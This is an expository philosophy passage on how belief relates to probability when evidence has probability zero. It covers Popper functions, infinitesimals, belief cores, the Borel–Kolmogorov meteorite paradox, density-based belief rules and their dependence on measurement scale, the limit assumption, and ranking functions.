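Spohn's 1986 theorem connects Popper functions with sequences of measures, assuming that probabilities are *countably additive*. This means that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive propositions, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Under this assumption, each Popper function comes from exactly one sequence of measures in which every measure gives probability one to some proposition that all earlier measures give probability zero. Every such sequence also yields a Popper function. The sequence can be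 infinite, but any group of measures in it must have a first member, because otherwise there might be no first measure to apply.

The main step in the proof is to show that there cannot be an endless series of propositions, each infinitely more probable than the one before. Suppose there were, and let U be the proposition that at least one of them is true. Each has probability zero given U, because the next one is infinitely more probable. By countable additivity, U would then have probability zero given U, which is impossible.

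If there are only finitely many worlds, the correspondence holds without any special assumption about additivity. Halpern also shows that in this case sequences of measures and infinitesimal probabilities can represent exactly the same preferences among bets. These sequences may break Spohn's condition, and those that do can represent opinions that no Popper function can.

For example, suppose heads has probability one half plus ε and tails one half minus ε, where ε is infinitesimal. In the corresponding sequence, the first measure gives each side probability one half and the second gives heads probability one. A person with these opinions would rather win a dollar on heads than a dollar on tails, but would prefer $1.01 on tails to either. A Popper function cannot distinguish heads from tails in this way because its values are ordinary real numbers. Vann McGee had proved a close correspondence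 between Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities and concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern replies that the correspondence holds only if one ignores infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities, which can matter to a decision.

Infinitesimal differences in probability can matter to belief too. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets whose chances of winning all differ, but only infinitesimally. With a threshold of 0.99, Goodman and Salow's original rule lets you believe that none of the ten least probable tickets will win, because the other 990 have a total probability of at least 0.99. This is an extreme version of their example about Alice and her 999 tickets, and their repaired rule avoids this result in the same way.

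With infinitely many worlds, a Popper function can represent some beliefs that no sequence of measures can. Halpern credits Stalnaker with an example in which someone picks a natural number at random and every number is equally likely. Each number has probability zero, but given that the number is 3 or 8, each of these has probability one half. A Popper function can represent this if it is not countably additive, but a sequence of measures cannot. The first measure in the sequence to give any number a positive probability would have to give every number the same probability. If that probability were 1/1,000, for example, 1,001 numbers would have a total probability above one. Infinitesimals can also represent the example, because one can give each number the same infinitesimal probability ε.

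Requiring countable additivity would exclude the example, but it causes a problem when the evidence could be any point on a continuum. Each measure in a sequence can give positive probability to only countably many exact positions of Bjorn's pointer, and it cannot give the same positive probability to infinitely many of them. A countably additive Popper function that let Bjorn learn any exact position would therefore have to make some positions infinitely more probable than others, although nothing about the scale justifies the difference.

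Infinitesimal probabilities are the most general of the three. Halpern proves that every sequence of measures matches some infinitesimal probability, but that the converse fails with infinitely many worlds, even under a suitable version of countable additivity. Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Triangulating Non-Archimedean Probability*, prove a looser equivalence for one well-behaved class of infinitesimal probabilities. Each probability in the class is infinitesimally close to some Popper function, and vice versa. This will usually be close enough for a theory that only compares conditional probabilities with a threshold.

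### Belief cores

If belief requires probability one, the lottery paradox returns when there is a continuum of possibilities. Suppose a pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere on a dial. For each position, the probability that the pointer will stop somewhere else is one. Someone who believed everything that has probability one would believe of every position that the pointer won't stop there, and these beliefs can't all be true.

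Bas van Fraassen used Popper functions to propose a stricter definition in 1995. A *belief core* is a non-empty proposition K such that every non-empty part of K is infinitely more probable than anything outside K. More exactly, if A is a non-empty proposition that entails K, and B is incompatible with K, then B has probability zero given "A or B". A person believes whatever some core entails.

The coin example has two cores, "heads or tails" and the proposition containing all four worlds. "Heads" alone is not a core, because tails is just as probable. On the dial, suppose any two positions are equally probable given that the pointer stops at one of the two. Then the only core is the whole dial, since any smaller set of positions would leave out a position just as probable as those inside it. The person therefore has no opinion about where the pointer will stop, and the paradox does not arise.

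If two propositions are cores, one entails the other. Suppose K and L were cores and each contained worlds that the other lacked. Let A be the part of K outside L, and B the part of L outside K. Given "A or B", B has probability zero because K is a core, and A has probability zero because L is a core. But these two probabilities must add up to 1. Cores are therefore nested like spheres, and Arló-Costa (2001) uses them in *Bayesian epistemology and epistemic conditionals* to derive both belief and belief change from conditional probability alone. Leitgeb's stable propositions are nested for a similar reason. Arló-Costa and Pedersen (2012) develop a general theory of cores in *Belief and probability*.

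In 2005, Horacio Arló-Costa and Rohit Parikh applied cores to defeasible inference. On their account, a person expects whatever some core entails, but fully believes only what every core entails. "If A, normally C" holds if the person would expect C after conditioning on A. With finitely many worlds, this means that C has probability one given A.

The penguin example shows why such a theory must allow for evidence of probability zero. If birds normally fly, the probability that Tweety flies, given that Tweety is a bird, is one. If penguins are birds that normally don't fly, the probability that Tweety is a penguin, given that Tweety is a bird, must then be zero. Learning that Tweety is a penguin would make the usual formula for conditional probability divide by zero, but a Popper function can still define the conditional probability. The zero is an idealization, since a small but nonzero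 fraction of real birds are penguins.

Arló-Costa and Parikh proved that their definition captures the patterns of reasoning that satisfy system P and rational monotonicity. To cover infinitely many possibilities, they had to give up countable additivity. For example, the defaults "if the number is at most *n*, it is normally *n*", one for each natural number *n*, are consistent with all the rules, but they make each number infinitely more probable than the one before, which countable additivity forbids.

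With these defaults, the ordering also has no most plausible world. For each *n*, the numbers from *n* upwards form a core, so there is no smallest core. A person would expect the number to be larger than 10, larger than 1,000, and so on without end. Any finite collection of these expectations could be true together, but not all of them. Countable additivity would guarantee a smallest core, and therefore a set of beliefs that can all be true at once.

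### A meteorite on a great circle

The repairs allow probabilities conditional on evidence of probability zero, but they do not determine what those probabilities should be. In the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, two natural ways of calculating them give different answers.

Suppose that the Earth is a perfect sphere, that a meteorite is about to hit it, and that regions of equal area are equally likely to be hit. You then learn that the meteorite landed exactly on the great circle formed by the Greenwich meridian and the meridian opposite it. This had probability zero, because a curve has no area. How probable is it that the meteorite landed within 60 degrees of the equator?

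One way to find out is to replace the circle with a very thin region around it and apply the usual formula to that. The answer depends on the shape of the region:

- *A band of constant width.* Take all places within a metre of the circle. Equal stretches of the circle are then equally likely, and two thirds of the circle lies within 60 degrees of the equator, so the answer is about 67%.
- *A wedge of longitudes.* Take all places whose longitude differs from that of the circle by less than a tiny angle. This region is widest at the equator and shrinks to a point at each pole, so more of its area is near the equator. About 87% of it lies within 60 degrees of the equator, as does 87% of the Earth's surface.

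The answers do not converge as the regions get thinner. Émile Borel discussed the puzzle early in the twentieth century, and in 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov concluded that a probability conditional on an isolated proposition of probability zero makes no sense.

The difference also affects belief. If the threshold is 0.8 and the question is whether the meteorite landed within 60 degrees of the equator, Goodman and Salow's rule has you believe that it did when the correct probability is 87%, but have no view when it is 67%. Both probabilities concern the same set of landing places, so a fixed plausibility ordering of those places would give you the same beliefs in either case.

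A Popper function must assign a single distribution to the circle. The reason for an even one, that no part of a circle is special, applies equally to every other great circle through the poles. Suppose, then, that the distribution is even on each of these circles. Every place except the poles lies on exactly one of them. Before learning which circle the meteorite hit, you would believe that it landed within 60 degrees of the equator, since the probability of that is 87%. Whichever circle you then learned it hit, the probability would fall to 67% and you would lose the belief. This would not violate Goodman and Salow's principle against foreseeable losses, which they state only for finitely many possible discoveries, but Schultheis's objection in Anna's case applies here too.

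Giving every such circle the 87% distribution avoids the loss. But it makes places near the poles less likely than other places on the same circle, although the poles have no special role in where meteorites fall. If we had drawn the map with its poles elsewhere on the Greenwich circle, different places would have come out as more likely by the same reasoning.

### Evidence as one cell of a partition

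The most common reply is that evidence is always one cell of a partition, the set of mutually exclusive things that the person might have learned. If you were going to learn which great circle through the poles the meteorite hit, the partition consists of those circles, and the right answer is 87%, because it avoids the foreseeable loss. If you were instead going to learn how far the meteorite landed from the Greenwich circle, and the distance turned out to be zero, the right answer is 67%. Kolmogorov's own theory makes conditional probability relative to a family of propositions in this way. In 2015, Michael Rescorla defended this treatment by comparing the paradox to cases in which people rationally hold different opinions about one thing because they think of it in two ways, as someone might with the morning star and the evening star.

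The reply fits well with the idea that worlds settle what evidence a person has. If worlds also specify what you were going to measure, learning the longitude leaves different worlds open than learning the distance does, even though the possible landing places are the same. No single proposition then has two conditional probabilities, and a plausibility ordering of these worlds can yield different beliefs in the two cases. The example of Alex and Carole's babysitter had the same solution.

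Goodman and Salow derive a general constraint from this idea. If people never lose evidence, and each world determines what they will learn, then whenever two possible bodies of evidence overlap, one contains the other. Halpern gives an example of what can happen otherwise. Suppose there are four worlds, A, B, C and D, and for certain pairs of them you might learn that one of the two is actual.

| If you learned | You would think |
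|---|---|
| A or B | Both are equally likely |
| C or D | Both are equally likely |
| A or C | C is twice as likely |
| B or D | B is twice as likely |

Each line is reasonable alone, but together they make C twice as likely as A, so twice as likely as B, so four times as likely as D, and so four times as likely as itself. No prior distribution or sequence of measures could produce these opinions. The requirement that Goodman and Salow suggested in 2021 does not exclude them, because any two of these pairs share at most one world, and opinions cannot disagree once only one world is left. Nesting excludes them. Halpern proves that if there are countably many possible bodies of evidence, arranged like the branches of a tree, some sequence of measures always yields the right conditional probabilities.

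Specifying the partition still does not fully determine the distribution on the Greenwich circle. Kolmogorov's theory requires the conditional probabilities for all the circles to average to the original probabilities, but changing the distribution on a single circle does not change the average. The theory therefore allows any distribution on that circle, so Spohn denies that it is a fundamental solution. A natural remedy is to require neighbouring circles to have similar distributions.

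This remedy has some support from the fact that real instruments never give exact readings. Someone who learns the longitude to the nearest tenth of a degree has evidence with positive probability, and the usual formula gives 87%, as it would for any finer reading. For someone who learns that the meteorite landed within 100 metres of the circle, the formula gives 67%. If exact evidence is only a convenient simplification of very precise evidence, it should give the same result as the measurement it replaces.

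It is less clear how to apply the partition reply to objective chances, since a meteorite can have a chance of landing near the equator even if nobody will measure anything. Alexander Meehan and Snow Zhang argued in 2021 that the paradox arises for physical probabilities too, and that it is a puzzle whichever formal theory of conditional probability one prefers.

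## Continuous quantities

Even when a person's evidence has positive probability, every answer to a question may have probability zero. Bjorn's digital scale can show only finitely many readings, so there was a positive probability that it would show 175.4. But his weight could be any real number in some range, so even after he sees the reading, the probability that he weighs exactly 175.4 pounds is still zero, as is the probability that he weighs exactly 300.

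Two simple rules for belief fail here in opposite ways, because each exact weight has probability zero. If Bjorn orders worlds by the probability of their answers, all the weights tie, so he cannot disregard any of them and learns nothing from the scale. If he instead believes everything that has probability one, he believes of each exact weight that it is not his, which leads to the lottery paradox again, as with the pointer on a dial.

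### Ordering by density

Goodman and Salow solve this problem by ordering worlds by probability density. The area under the density curve between two values is the probability that the quantity lies between them. The curve's height at a value is roughly the probability of a very short interval around that value, divided by the interval's length. One world is at least as normal as another if the curve is at least as high at the first world's answer as at the second's. The test for a sufficient difference stays the same, because the probability that things are more normal than in a given world can be positive even when each answer has probability zero.

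Suppose Bjorn's evidence yields a bell curve centred on the reading, with standard deviation σ. The density at weight x is

f(x) = (1 ÷ σ√(2π)) × e^(−(x − 175.4)² ÷ 2σ²).

A world's normality depends only on the size of the error in it, and worlds with smaller errors are more normal.

| Error | Probability of a smaller error | Can Bjorn disregard it at threshold 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 68.3% | No |
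| 1.64σ | 89.9% | No |
| 1.96σ | 95.0% | Yes |
| 2.58σ | 99.0% | Yes |

Bjorn believes that his weight is within 1.96σ of the reading. If σ is 0.51 pounds, that is within one pound, as in the simple model of his scale. (Single points have probability zero, so it makes little difference whether such ranges include their endpoints.)

Statisticians call this range a highest-density region. It contains the values with the greatest probability density, including just enough of them to reach the threshold. No shorter range has the same probability, because values outside the region are less dense, and replacing any part of it would take a longer stretch of them. If the curve has two peaks, the region can consist of two separate intervals. Bayesian statisticians already summarize probability distributions this way, which Goodman and Salow count in their theory's favour. A Lockean with the same threshold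 would say that Bjorn also believes his weight differs from the reading by more than 0.03 pounds, because that too is 95% probable.

The bell curve also changes how much Bjorn knows when the scale is wrong. In the simple model, one world was sufficiently more normal than another if its error was at least a pound smaller. With the bell curve, the required difference shrinks as the errors grow. If the scale is off by 0.51 pounds, then with margins Bjorn knows that his weight is within about 1.23 pounds of the reading, instead of 1.51 as in the simple model.

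Some questions have both answers with positive probability and answers with probability zero. Suppose a new light bulb has a 0.1% chance of being dead on arrival, and otherwise burns for some length of time, where each exact length has probability zero. Goodman and Salow compare two answers by probability if either has positive probability, and by density otherwise. If the question is exactly how long the bulb will burn, the answer that it is dead on arrival is more normal than any other, so you cannot believe that it will work. The same problem arose for the computer and its random number, and a coarser question avoids it here too.

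### The side of a square and its area

Another drawback of density is that it depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a square's side is between 0 and 1 metre long, and equal ranges of length are equally probable. The density is then the same at every length, so all lengths are equally normal and you can't rule any out, whatever the threshold.

We can also measure the same square by its area. The probability that the area is below a is the probability that the side is below √a, which is √a. The density of the area is therefore 1 ÷ (2√a), which is greater for smaller areas. The table shows why, using four equal ranges of area.

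| Area (square metres) | Side (metres) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.71 | 21% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 16% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 | 13% |

With a threshold of 0.9, you can disregard an area a if √a is at least 0.9, so you believe that the area is below 0.81 square metres. This implies that the side is below 0.9 metres, which you did not believe when you measured by length.

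This puzzle resembles a well-known objection to the principle of indifference, under which people should treat possibilities as equally probable if they have no reason to favour any. Someone who knows nothing about a square gets different probabilities by applying the principle to its side length than by applying it to its area. In this puzzle, however, the probabilities stay the same and only the ordering changes.

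A density is probability divided by the size of a range of answers, and probabilities alone do not determine that size. If one scale is a smooth increasing function of another, the density on the new scale is the old density divided by the slope of that function. Changing metres to feet divides every density by the same number, so the ordering of answers stays the same. Changing from a square's side length to its area divides the density by twice the side length, which raises the density of small squares relative to large ones.

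Less natural scales can support almost any probable belief. One such scale matches length except that it doubles the size of the range between 0.45 and 0.55 metres. The density in that range is half what it is elsewhere, so at threshold 0.9 you believe that the side is not between 0.45 and 0.55 metres. Stretching other ranges instead could support the belief that the side lies outside any chosen range whose probability is 10% or less. These beliefs cannot all be true together, although those on any single scale can.

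The choice of scale matters much less when a measurement is precise. If Bjorn used the logarithm of his weight, the limits of his belief would move by only about 0.0015 pounds, because the logarithm's slope is nearly constant over the range his evidence makes probable.

### Waiting for an atom to decay

Goodman and Salow face the problem of scale in a case about a radioactive atom with a mean lifetime of one year. However old the atom is, the probability that it will last at least r more years is e^(−r).

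The remaining time r, in years, also has density e^(−r), so shorter times are always more normal. At threshold 0.95, you believe that the atom will decay within about three years, but you can't rule out that it will decay in the next second.

Goodman and Salow think you should be able to rule this out. They compare the decay to your next urge to sneeze, or the next email from someone who writes now and then. You expect such things to happen within a decade, but not in the next second. So they measure time by its logarithm. On this scale, one day is as far from ten days as one year is from ten years. The density becomes r × e^(−r), which starts near zero, peaks at one year and then falls. The limits of the highest-density region have equal density and enclose 95% of the probability. They are about 15 days and 4.8 years, so you believe the atom will decay between those times.

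As with the 100 coins, the question must also be how much longer the atom will last from now. Suppose you ask instead how long after its creation the atom will decay, still on the logarithmic scale. At first the two questions give the same beliefs. But after about 58 days without a decay, the second question no longer lets you rule out that the atom is about to decay, and after a year, immediate decay is the most normal outcome. With the question about remaining time, you always believe that the atom will last at least another 15 days.

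Goodman and Salow defend the logarithmic scale as mathematically natural and cite psychological research suggesting that people perceive durations this way. That perception may explain why an immediate decay would seem odd, but it is less clear why it should affect what people may believe about an atom. The atom has about a 4% chance of decaying in the next 15 days and about a 1.5% chance of decaying in the 15 days beginning a year from now. On the logarithmic scale, you can disregard the first possibility but not the second.

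### Choosing a scale

One reply is that each quantity has a privileged scale. This is most plausible where a theory of measurement supports a particular scale, for example because errors on it follow a bell curve. But length and area are both legitimate physical quantities, and the description of the square gives no reason to prefer either.

A common alternative in statistics avoids densities by leaving out equal probabilities at each end of the range. In the decay case, leaving out 2.5% at each end gives the belief that the atom will last between about 9 days and 3.7 years. This range is the same on any scale that keeps the times in order. This method corresponds to an ordering on which the most normal value is the median, the value that the quantity is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

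This ordering gives bad results if the probability has two peaks. If a letter is equally likely to date from around 1900 or around 1950, the ordering makes 1925 the most normal date. It also fails for the position of a hand on an unmarked dial, since a circle has no ends. Goodman and Salow acknowledge that statisticians have criticized ordering by density for lopsided distributions, where it can disagree with standard tests, but they find its distinctive results appealing in the decay case.

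A second reply is to ask a coarser question, so that each answer has a positive probability. People rarely care about the exact value of a duration. In their work on belief revision, Goodman and Salow suggest dividing waiting times into ranges, each ten times as long as the one before. But one could also use ranges of equal length, and choosing between these divisions raises the same problem as choosing a scale.

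| Question about the remaining time | Belief at threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Exact time, measured in years | Less than 3 years |
| In which year from now? | Less than 3 years |
| Exact time, measured by its logarithm | Between 15 days and 4.8 years |
| In which tenfold range (such as 0.1 to 1 year)? | Between 3.7 days and 10 years |

A coarser question can also have a continuum of answers. Suppose a dart player's throws scatter around the centre of the board in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres both horizontally and vertically. If the question is where the next dart will land, the centre is the most normal place, and at threshold 0.95 you believe that the dart will land within about 24.5 centimetres of it. If the question is only how far from the centre it will land, very short distances have a low density, because little of the board is that close to the centre. You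 then believe that the dart will land between about 1.1 and 25 centimetres away.

The third reply leaves the choice to context. Goodman and Salow hold that context determines the question, but in the square example the question alone does not settle the choice. A side of 0.5 metres and an area of 0.25 square metres are the same answer, since they hold in exactly the same worlds. Their formal theory therefore adds a *measuring function*, which assigns a number to each answer. Context would have to supply this function as well.

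Someone discussing how much glass the square needs could then truly say that you believe its area is below 0.81 square metres, while someone discussing how much edging it needs could truly deny that you believe its side is below 0.9 metres. These remarks concern the same proposition, so making both in one conversation would be awkward. Anyone who gives this reply also has to explain why no context supplies the scale that stretches the middle lengths.

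### Orderings with no most plausible world

Squares with smaller areas are always more normal, and there is no smallest square, so the ordering has no most normal world. Lewis discussed the same structure in his theory of counterfactuals. The assumption that there are always closest worlds where the antecedent is true is called the *limit assumption*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* reports Lewis's example against the assumption that there are always closest worlds. In the example, a line is actually one inch long. For any world where the line is longer than an inch, there is a closer world where it exceeds an inch by less. If a counterfactual were true whenever its consequent held in all the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, then every counterfactual beginning "If the line were longer than an inch" would be true, because there are no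 such closest worlds.

Lewis's own truth condition avoids this because it requires only that some sphere contain A-worlds and that C be true in all the A-worlds in that sphere. On this condition, if the line were longer than an inch, it would be shorter than 1.1 inches but not shorter than an inch.

John Pollock and Hans Herzberger pointed out a drawback of this solution. On this solution, if the line were longer than an inch, it would be shorter than 1.01 inches, shorter than 1.001 inches, and so on for every length above one inch. Any finite number of these consequents could be true together with the antecedent, but not all of them. The truths about what would be the case are therefore closed under reasoning from finitely many premises but not from infinitely many.

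Stalnaker, who accepts the limit assumption, replied that very small differences usually do not count towards similarity. If differences of less than a millimetre do not count, there can be closest worlds. But one cannot treat lengths as equal whenever they are less than a millimetre apart, because many such differences add up to a large one. One has to sort the lengths into bands, as a defender of collapse sorted the errors of Bjorn's scale.

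The limit assumption also needs careful wording when some worlds are incomparable. Suppose there is an endless series of more and more plausible worlds, and one other world incomparable with all of them. That world counts as most plausible because no world is more plausible than it, so a person who used the simplest rule would believe everything true in it and ignore the series. To prevent this, one can require that every world in a set either be most plausible or be less plausible than one that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Stefan Kaufmann (2017) with showing that the limit assumption is a family of assumptions, which differ according to the rest of the theory.

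For belief, a threshold can replace the limit assumption. If any difference in normality were enough to disregard the less normal world, you could disregard every world in the area example, because there is always a more normal one with a smaller area. No world would then be compatible with your beliefs. With a threshold of 0.9, a world is sufficiently more normal than another only if its typicality, the probability that things are no more normal than in that world, is at least ten times as high. Typicality is never above 1, so you cannot disregard any world whose typicality is above 0.1, which in this example means any world where the side is below 0.9 metres.

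The same reasoning shows that chains of sufficient differences must end. A world where the side is 0.997 metres has a typicality of 0.003. One step to a sufficiently more normal world raises this to at least 0.03, and a second step raises it to at least 0.3. A third step would take it above 1, which is impossible.

A rule that compares only densities gives no such guarantee. If you extended Lin and Kelly's rule to densities with a ratio of 3, you would disregard every area, because for each one, any area less than a ninth as large has more than three times the density. A higher ratio would not help, because the density grows without limit as the area approaches zero.

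Goodman and Salow's formal definition originally required that there be no endless series of worlds, each sufficiently more normal than the one before. This ensures that some open world is always compatible with a person's beliefs. In their later work on knowledge, Goodman and Salow drop the requirement and mention a definition of belief modelled on Lewis's. On that definition, a person believes p if there is a set of open worlds where p is true that meets two conditions:

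- The set contains every open world that is at least as normal as one of its members.
- Every open world outside the set is sufficiently less normal than one of its members.

If all differences in area were sufficient, you would believe that the area was below 0.1, below 0.01, and so on without end. You would no longer believe outright contradictions, but your beliefs still could not all be true.

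### Ranks on infinite sets

If every world has a whole-number rank, the limit assumption holds. Any non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member, so any non-empty set of worlds contains at least one with the lowest rank. This need not be true if ranks can be any non-negative real number. If the rank of each world were the scale's error in pounds, and Bjorn learned that the scale was not perfectly accurate, no remaining world would have the lowest rank.

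Whole-number ranks also do not depend on the choice between length and area, since one assigns them to worlds directly. But they cannot make every smaller error more plausible than every larger one. Infinitely many errors lie between one with rank 1 and one with rank 3, and only rank 2 is available for them. Many errors of different sizes must therefore share a rank, which again means sorting them into bands, and using whole numbers does not determine where the bands should begin and end.

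One can also assign ranks to propositions without first ranking worlds. In *Ranking Functions*, Huber distinguishes three versions of the law that a disjunction has the same rank as its least disbelieved disjunct.

| Version of the law | Disjunctions it covers | Beliefs that can always be true together |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely minimitive | Those with finitely many parts | Any finite number |
| Countably minimitive | Also those whose parts form an infinite list | Any that form a list |
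| Completely minimitive | All | All of them |

If each proposition gets the lowest rank of any world in it, the ranking is completely minimitive. But ranks assigned directly to propositions may satisfy only the weaker versions of minimitivity, and then a proposition's rank need not be the lowest rank of its worlds.

For example, a ranking of propositions about Bjorn's weight could assign rank 0 to every proposition with positive probability, rank 1 to every non-empty proposition with probability zero, and infinite rank to the empty proposition. These ranks are countably minimitive because the disjunction of an infinite list of propositions with probability zero also has probability zero. Each exact weight has rank 1, but the proposition that Bjorn has some weight or other has rank 0.

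With these ranks, Bjorn believes exactly the propositions with probability one. So for each exact weight, he believes that it is not his, as he did under the simple rule that led to inconsistent beliefs. Huber shows that the finite and countable versions of the law guarantee only finite and countable consistency, but there are uncountably many exact weights.

Ranks on propositions come from ranks on worlds if three conditions hold: every disjunction or conjunction of ranked propositions, even an infinite one, also has a rank; the ranks are completely minimitive, meaning that any such disjunction has the lowest rank found among its disjuncts; and no non-empty proposition has infinite rank. Each world can then be given the rank of the strongest proposition true in it. The familiar law for "A or B" is therefore not enough if all of Bjorn's beliefs about his weight are to be true together, because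 it covers only finitely many weights at a time.
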